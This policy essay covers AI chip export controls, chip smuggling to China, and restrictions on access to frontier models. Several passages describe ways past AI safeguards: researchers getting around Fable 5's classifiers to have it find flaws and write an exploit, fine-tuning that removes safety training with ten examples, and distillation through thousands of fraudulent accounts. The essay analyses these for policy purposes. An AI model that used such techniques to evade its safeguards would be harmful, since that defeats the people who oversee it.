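One way to estimate smuggling is to compare two countries' trade records. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion was all Nvidia servers at about $34,000 a chip, roughly the average in the Megaspeed case below, it would amount to about 95,000 chips. But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. The method also misses any chips that smugglers hid from Chinese customs.

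Another method is to count the chips where they are supposed to be. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, at a cost of at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

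Servers' power requirements can also reveal smuggling. In the Super Micro case, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Grunewald points out that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. It seems more likely that the servers went elsewhere than that one little-known company had taken a large share of the country's capacity.

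The largest estimate comes from two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. They said she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which took about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be six times the number of H200s that Grunewald thinks arrived legally. This estimate is also the hardest to check, and it may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases and the trade gap, so adding the estimates together could count some chips twice.

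### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries over the internet. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and others. Before November 2026, this was generally considered legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. The text of the new rule is stricter about some past arrangements, but Morrison Foerster considers that position open to challenge.

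ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a forecast that foreign cloud services would give China compute equal to 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026. Epoch AI's data centre figures imply that the world had the equivalent of about 44 million H100s in mid-2026. If China has acquired a tenth of that, the compute it rents in 2026 is equal to nearly a quarter of its own. This comparison is rough because the numbers come from different studies.

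The forecast dates from October, before the new rule required a licence for much of this renting. Cutting off rented compute is easier than recovering smuggled chips, because the data centre's owner can close the account. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) says that Chinese companies were hurrying to rent more capacity abroad in November because they feared that the Nvidia scandal would lead to tighter rules.

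### Why the gap between models is smaller

China's AI models are much closer to America's than its data centres are. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Sovereign by necessity?* summarises tests of its hacking skills by British and American government institutes. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times.

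The gap was wider on a harder test, which involved exploiting flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. The most capable American models gained full control in about 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. These tests cover only hacking, and the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The results still suggest that Chinese developers can get much further than one might expect with a tenth of the world's compute.

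Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so a developer with a tenth of the chips can build a model more than a tenth as good. Better methods and distillation from American models also reduce the compute needed. A country's total compute affects the quality of its best model less than it affects how many people and automated agents can use that model at once, because every running copy needs chips.

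Kimi K3 is also poor evidence that Chinese developers can do without American chips. According to Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald, a drone distributor got banned Nvidia servers from a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer and rents them to Moonshot inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If the documents are accurate, Kimi K3's quality partly reflects failures in the controls, and stricter enforcement could widen the gap.

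### Objections to the controls

The most immediate cost is lost sales. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from advanced chips in China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there from weaker ones in its latest quarter. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Companies argue that they need this income to fund the research that keeps them ahead.

This argument is weaker while AI chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell most of the chips barred from China to other buyers. The argument is stronger for ASML, which earns money from servicing machines already in Chinese factories, work that no other customer will pay for.

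A more serious objection is that controls encourage China to replace American chips with its own, giving Chinese chip designers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. In *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, Hart (2026) describes a reported plan by the developer DeepSeek to install 160,000 Huawei chips at one data centre, and says that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. If so, lifting the controls might not win those buyers back.

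Chinese replacements for Nvidia's chips still fall far short. Somala and Bye (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. They think Huawei will improve a great deal by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, since export controls restrict its best ways of increasing output. The controls on chipmaking machines and memory are therefore especially important. Without them, a ban on finished chips would shield Huawei from competition in China while leaving it free to buy what it needs to make more chips.

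Another problem, according to Gupta and Reddie, is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Ukraine's army runs AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on cheap processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Researchers in China have built a dataset for training software to recognise the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. No plausible limit on advanced chips would stop either project. Gupta and Reddie would prefer governments to define the harms they want to prevent and test what AI systems can do.

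Belfield accepts that thresholds are only a proxy, but governments often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it, when it may be too late to prevent harm or theft. Thresholds also do not affect most companies, because very few can afford the largest training runs. Belfield was defending limits on training runs. Limits on chips are even cruder, because they apply before anyone knows what the chips will train. Tests cannot replace them for the same reason, since an exporter has to decide whether to ship a server before the model it might help to train exists.

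The drone example therefore shows that chip controls cannot keep AI out of weapons, which is a good reason not to justify them that way. It is weaker evidence about the largest general-purpose models, which still need a lot of compute. Gupta and Reddie are more persuasive about politics. They argue that officials who never specified which harm a threshold was meant to prevent could easily trade it away, and they point to the repeal of the Diffusion Rule and the sale of H200s for a share of the revenue. Both debates were largely about American business.

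### How Nvidia's scandal revived the controls

Nvidia had a strong commercial interest in looser controls. In 2025 it successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act, a chip measure, from the annual defence bill. In May of that year, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed suggest why a government might not want to rely on the seller to check its customers. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, about three weeks after the United States had blocked sales to Chinese-owned firms worldwide and four days after a newly created Singaporean company took ownership of it. McGuire notes that Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended that year with $33 million in assets and later bought chips worth about 140 times as much.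 Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, a month after Huang's statement, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it.

This became a national scandal only when it involved Huang's private life. On 8 November 2026 Nvidia opened an investigation into Huang, who had admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive to whom he is not related. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. He resigned on 12 November. Reuters reported that White House officials were discussing whether to remove the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whom members of Congress accused of leniency.

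The remote access rule appeared three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. That is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own rule, and may mean that the White House no longer trusted the Commerce Department to write it.

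The scandal probably sped up stricter controls more than it created them. Lawyers had expected parts of the rule, and congressional leaders had moved three chip measures into the defence bill by mid-July, almost four months earlier (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But the GAIN AI Act had reached the defence bill too, and Nvidia had got it removed. That was much harder for Nvidia to do again after the scandal. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the new measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed.

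That same day, Huang testified to Scott's committee. Nvidia had reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. He acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said he had probably become aware of the possibility around 2025. He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Senator Jim Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now claimed to support it.

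Stigma worked here much as it had with Textron's cluster munitions. The scandal changed what the government was willing to allow, but did little to threaten Nvidia's sales directly because customers still needed its chips. Nvidia also made concessions once they required little sacrifice, since it had already stopped selling H200s in China. One concession could matter more, because it might make it harder for another company like Megaspeed to lose 50,000 chips. On 30 November, Nvidia said that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its chips for government audits.

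### What Congress may add

The defence bill would carry three chip measures, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Supporters now also call it the SI Overwatch Act, because the Trump administration has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would have let the Commerce Department restrict chip rentals, which the Overwatch bill now also addresses.

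The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make companies track the location of exported AI chips or monitor their inventories. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules. McGuire says the MATCH Act would ban exports of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the most advanced lithography tools that China can still buy. Negotiators have softened the part on servicing, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban.

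The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026), but both chambers still have to pass a common text. On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was still urging the Senate to do so. The odds look good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The public also leans in favour: in a survey published on 3 December, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. The head of an AI safety campaign group estimated the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65% (Marketplace, *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026).

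A law would mainly make the controls harder to reverse. The government abandoned one set of chip rules in 2025 and relaxed another without needing a vote, and it could drop the November rule in the same way.

Much of the controls' success will also depend on other governments, since the missing chips passed through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Taiwan is in the best position to help, because its government can monitor almost every advanced chip as it leaves the island. Stan (2026), in *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*, reported on 7 December that Taiwan was investigating servers smuggled to China through third countries and considering wider export controls of its own.

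## Can governments and companies restrict access to powerful AI models?

Governments and companies can restrict access to an AI model as long as its weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on the two newest models from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic shut both down worldwide almost at once, and customers waited nearly three weeks to regain access to the one that had been public. No government could have caused such a shutdown of an open-weight model, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restricting a model can delay the spread of its capabilities, but rivals can shorten the delay by training their own models on its answers.

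### What a supplier can withhold

A supplier can withhold a model's weights, access to a model it hosts, or particular dangerous functions, such as writing code to break into computers.

| What the supplier withholds | How | Can it take back what it has granted? | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Keeps the file secret | No | Theft, or another developer's open-weight model |
| The right to query a hosted model | Checks customers and closes accounts | Yes, though customers keep the answers they already have | Foreign subsidiaries, false accounts and resellers |
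| Dangerous functions | Trains the model to refuse, and blocks risky requests automatically | Yes | Requests worded to slip past the safeguards |

Keeping the weights secret makes the other two controls possible. Someone who has the weights doesn't need an account and can remove the safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The model was a hosted one that customers were allowed to fine-tune, so hosted models are at risk too. But a host can inspect the examples that customers submit or stop offering fine-tuning, and nobody can do either for a copy on somebody else's machine.

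A model's host can cut off a customer by refusing their requests. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because every copy runs without its help. It can take down its own download page, but by then other people have the file and can share it.

The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Even at half a byte each, they would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips, and few people own that many. But cloud companies in many countries will run a popular model for a fee, so to block access, a government would need all of them to refuse.

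### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months before the government stepped in, Anthropic itself decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in an operating system known for its security had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

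This was a staged release, in which a developer starts with a few trusted users and adds more as it learns about the risks. Anthropic gave access to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It hoped they would fix the flaws in their software before attackers had similar models. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries.

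Critics disliked how much this left to one company. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now had powerful ways to attack almost every well-known piece of software. Platformer added that the incentive to steal Anthropic's model weights had just increased.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic tried to sell this kind of model more widely by withholding only its dangerous functions. It released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, but with strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far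 from anything harmful.

Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models for its cloud customers, found a way around the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government then learned of the researchers' report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the requirement covered its own foreign employees and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

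The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Such letters are quick to issue because fewer people have to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed this letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that on the same day another developer limited access to its new models to trusted partners at the government's request. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls altogether. Customers worldwide regained access to Fable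 5 on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, warn officials quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and compute for joint research.

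If a safeguard had a 1% chance of failing on each independent attempt, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the company can notice the blocked requests and close the account, and the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help the attacker. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly so that it can investigate such attempts, whereas nobody can watch for them on a privately run copy of an open-weight model.

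### Was the directive justified?

A government that hears about a bypass may not know for days how serious it is. It can restore access to a hosted model later, but it can't undo an attack. Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that officials feared military intelligence services in China and elsewhere would use the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who oppose the controls, accept in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that such a model could give a hostile actor real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed.

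The directive also gave the government leverage over other developers. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had other tools it could use if they did not join the scheme.

However, the bypass seems to have given attackers very little. When Anthropic tested older and weaker models, several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every one it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts agreed. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that other public models, including Chinese ones, could do everything Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. More than 80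 security executives and experts signed an open letter that he had helped to organise. If they were right, foreign attackers who lost access to Fable 5 could still get these capabilities by downloading another model.

The directive was also badly matched to the danger. A bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the directive would have left Americans free to use Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart from foreign users. The new classifier dealt with the problem better because it checks everyone's requests.

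The directive did not cover American citizens or permanent residents, and many foreign-born engineers at American labs are one or the other. Some critics therefore overstated its effect. Graylin and Rosenwasser, for example, say that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the labs' engineers out of their own models. They cite the share of technical staff who are foreign-born, which is up to 70%.

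They also see the directive's influence in a series of rival releases. Within days, the Chinese developer Z.ai published an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders, and a Japanese company promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Training a large model takes longer than that, so the directive can have affected only the timing and advertising of these releases. It may have affected customers more. Businesses and governments in allied countries had lost a tool without warning, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that this had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

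Anthropic's own restriction in April caused far less trouble because nobody yet relied on Mythos Preview. Anthropic also chose its partners by what they defended and whether they met its security requirements, whereas the Commerce Department chose by nationality. But Anthropic was not accountable to anyone for its choices, and a voluntary restriction binds only the company that adopts it. A government can impose one rule on every developer, including those that don't want to restrict access, though in June the Commerce Department wrote to only one developer.

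### Does using a model count as an export?

Anthropic's customers send requests and get answers without receiving the model's weights. The letter treated this as an export, which contradicted the bureau's earlier advice. Mayer Brown cites three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Members of Congress had also proposed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests they thought it had none.

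Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument the government might have made in its defence, that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology because a customer can distil the model from its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because American rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export, even though skilled engineers can work backwards from the program to something like its original code.

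A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which made a ruling on the question less likely.

### What export controls say about weights

The law on weights is clearer, because sending a file abroad is much more like shipping goods. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its limits on chips, also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since a licence could not keep those capabilities from anyone. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule, so nobody found out whether the control on weights would work.

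Most other countries rely on control lists agreed in groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. These lists don't name AI models, but SIPRI explains that they can still apply. Software may need a licence if its makers "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item, such as a missile. Technical information may need one if it is "required" for the item to reach the performance that the list controls.

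Basic learning algorithms almost never meet these tests, because people use them for many purposes. Training data is more likely to meet them, since someone has to select and label it for a particular use. Thousands of labelled radar images of warships, for example, are probably meant for a military system. A finished model may also meet the tests if it was built for a military task. But a general-purpose model that could help with the same task was not specially designed for it, so the lists mostly don't cover frontier AI. Governments can also require licences for unlisted items intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military users in countries under a UN arms embargo.

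Export controls generally exempt software and information in the public domain, so a developer might need a licence to send a specialised military model to one foreign customer but not to publish it for everyone.

Officials would also struggle to enforce controls on model weights. A file leaves no trace at the border, so investigators have to look for evidence on the exporter's computers. SIPRI recommends that governments say which uses of AI worry them most and list specific sensitive products, such as facial recognition systems. That would help with specialised models, but not with a general-purpose model whose dangerous capabilities are a small part of what it can do.

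### Access through foreign subsidiaries

Chinese companies can buy access to American models through subsidiaries in other countries, much as spyware vendors use foreign subsidiaries to escape export rules. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes reports that OpenAI and Google had served Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. That list limits what the Pentagon can buy and did not stop American developers from selling to the subsidiaries.

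Each developer had its own policy, so a company that one turned away could try another. Google allowed customers in Singapore and Hong Kong as long as they did not distil its models. OpenAI served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thought it could enforce its rules, and in June it suspended users linked to Alibaba. Anthropic restricted access in China and Hong Kong and reportedly cracked down on distillation through Singapore subsidiaries.

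The Atlantic Council wants developers and their resellers to find out who ultimately owns each customer. The US government already requires something similar for chips. The November 2026 rule on rented compute is based on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster explains. A similar rule for models would close the simplest route to access, but it would do little to stop customers who lie about who they are.

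### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation spreads a model's abilities without anyone stealing the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Rivals can also use it without permission to copy the abilities of another developer's model.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Freifeld reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

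The Alibaba figures imply an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might need. Anthropic had to work out that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts were part of the same campaign, because looking for unusually heavy users would not have been enough to catch it.

In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the same four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), advises developers to share information about suspicious activity and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. But if developers alter answers this way, a wrongly suspected customer will get worse answers without knowing it.

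### How much does distillation explain?

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters, in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

The advisory's details fit the more modest view better. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both models first appeared, so it could have helped only with later versions. The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. The data may have improved the finished model,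 but most of Kimi K3's ability must have come from somewhere else.

The quantities also suggest that distillation was only part of how the companies built their models. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, whereas developers typically train a large model on trillions. Answers from a strong model are far more useful per token than ordinary web pages, especially for teaching a model to reason or write software. But a company still needs its own chips, data and engineers to build a model that can learn from those answers.

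If distillation were the main explanation for Chinese developers' progress, closing accounts would slow them more than chip controls would. If it is one of several explanations, closing accounts will slow them somewhat, and chip controls will remain important.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Tests from 2026 suggest that the lag is now a matter of months, though it varies widely by task.

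Hacking tests give the clearest dates. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model had completed a realistic simulated attack on a company from start to finish. In July Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed the simulated company attack described in the previous section, though only once. If the two simulations were about equally hard, Kimi K3 could sometimes do in July what no public model could do four months earlier. *Sovereign by necessity?* adds that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

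Kimi K3 was further behind on harder work. By April, Mythos Preview was finding flaws in every major browser and writing code to exploit many of those flaws. Three months later, Kimi K3 could not gain full control in any of the tests on browser software. The gap may be much smaller in ordinary programming. Stamos said that on many coding tasks GLM-5.2 scored only a few percentage points below Claude Opus 4.8, then one of Anthropic's best public models.

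The lag could also be shorter than these tests suggest, because they cover only models that developers have published. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that China recently announced two or three programmes that can find flaws about as well as Mythos. Kimi K3's results give reason to doubt that Chinese developers had generally caught up by July, but there could still be a better system that nobody outside China has tested.

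In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as its Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

Withholding a model is useful only until an open-weight model can do the same things. By that standard, Anthropic had good reason to hold back Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of anything people could download. The government had much less reason to shut down Fable 5 over a bypass that exposed capabilities already available in Kimi K2.7.

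The lag also depends on how developers release their closed models. If anyone can query a model, rivals can use its outputs for distillation, so limiting access to vetted customers may keep open-weight developers behind for longer.

### Does restriction weaken defenders?

Hacking skills are hard to restrict because attackers and defenders need much the same ones. A security team looks for flaws in its own software just as an attacker would, and Stamos points out that a model can't write secure code unless it can find the flaws in it. During the June shutdown, defenders lost Fable 5 while attackers could still use open-weight models. Gomes argues more broadly that people who lose access to supervised services often move to ones where nobody can see what they are doing.

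Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It says hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced security tools, but its programme had reached only about 200 by June.

But a small group can protect many others if its members maintain widely used software. When one of them fixes a flaw in an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, even without access to Mythos. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now slows defenders more than finding them does. Giving the model to thousands more people at once might therefore have produced more reports than anyone could act on.

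This argument is convincing for the first few months of a new capability, when attackers don't have it and the most important software is still full of flaws. It gets weaker as open-weight models catch up. It also applies poorly to hospitals and water companies that want a model to watch their own networks for intruders, since no software maker can do that for them.

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its partner programme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the level that fits their work. This should give many more defenders access without opening the models to everyone. But the US government cut off foreign defenders in June and might do so again, so many of them will want an open-weight model as a backup.

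## Can know-how be restricted, and how much time does denial buy?

Governments can slow the spread of know-how, but they have rarely stopped it for long. In the 1990s the United States failed to keep encryption code from spreading abroad, whereas the practical skill of building centrifuges to enrich uranium has spread more slowly. AI depends on both code and practical skill. Denial gains less time when a capability is quickly getting cheaper. If AI prices are falling as fast as one estimate suggests, a barrier that makes a capability ten times as expensive delays it by about eleven months.

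### Encryption left the country as a book

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s the US government listed strong encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. It generally let companies export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 computers.

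In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for about three years over possible violations of US export rules, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The rules covered software but not printed books, so anyone could legally mail a copy abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

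Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, also sued the government in 1995, arguing that source code is speech protected by the constitution. A federal judge agreed, as did two of three appeal judges in May 1999. The court then decided to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules first, so the ruling never became a settled precedent. American software companies had also been complaining that they were losing customers to foreign rivals. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials.

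The controls did have some effect, because most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their web browser, and American companies shipped browsers with weaker encryption to foreign customers. Anyone who cared enough could still get PGP, so the controls probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary users much more than for criminals and spies. The controls also harmed security after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

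### Centrifuges need more than drawings

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, so that the heavier atoms drift outwards and the lighter ones, which a bomb needs, collect near the middle. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

R. Scott Kemp's 2014 paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* used the history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries to argue that states could build centrifuges without foreign suppliers. Many of these programmes followed a simple design by German and Austrian scientists whom the Soviet Union had captured after the Second World War. One of the scientists, Gernot Zippe, rebuilt it at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s, largely from memory and with little help. If so few people could do that with the tools of the time, a government that wants centrifuges today should be able to make them,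 whatever suppliers refuse to sell.

The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch gives supplier controls more credit. She argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that they slowed nuclear programmes even where they didn't stop them. Libya bought designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but gave up in 2003 without having enriched any uranium. Iran got designs from the same network in 1987 and first made reactor-grade uranium in 2006. Pakistan had been much quicker, getting many of its parts from European companies that faced looser controls. Khan brought designs home from the Netherlands in the mid-1970s, and Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium within about ten years.

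This comparison probably overstates the effect of the controls. Pakistan also had Khan's experience in the Dutch industry, and a government that badly wanted a bomb after India's test in 1974. The countries that most needed foreign parts tended to have the weakest engineering, so they might have been slow even without controls. Controls seem to have delayed weak programmes by years and strong ones by much less.

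Libya and Iran had enough drawings but lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by doing and cannot fully write down, such as how to keep a fast rotor from shaking itself apart. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists who interviewed American bomb designers in the 1990s, concluded that even these experts relied on judgement that the world could lose if a generation stopped practising. Nuclear controls could also restrict a material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls these controls enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb depends on enriched uranium.

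The scanned copy of PGP was the complete program, so people could run it without learning anything more, whereas someone with a centrifuge drawing still has years of work to do.

### Training methods and the people who know them

The weights of a finished AI model are like PGP, since a copy works as well as the original. Training methods fall somewhere in between. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method and the model's raw reasoning secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked similarly, and published an account of its training. Once o1 was on sale, every rival knew that the approach worked, which may have been the most valuable part of the secret.

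Other parts of training are more like building centrifuges. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, describes how much engineering it takes to keep chips busy as they get faster and developers split the work among more of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A rival can learn which ideas hold up by paying for large experiments or by hiring someone who has already run them.

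Developers can do little to stop the hiring. Many of the leading American ones are based in California, which doesn't enforce contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor. The law does forbid taking trade secrets. In 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with uploading more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. But an engineer who simply remembers how something works leaves no trail of uploads. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says there is no technological obstacle to governments tracking key researchers. Doing so would be politically difficult, because it would mean monitoring the location and employment of people who had done nothing wrong.

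Governments could also try to limit what researchers publish. American law already does this for nuclear weapons design, and a 1951 act lets the government block publication of patent applications that threaten national security. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* treats both as precedents for making AI researchers submit their results for review. The nuclear rule has not always worked. In 1979 the government got a court order barring the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case six months later after a newspaper published similar information.

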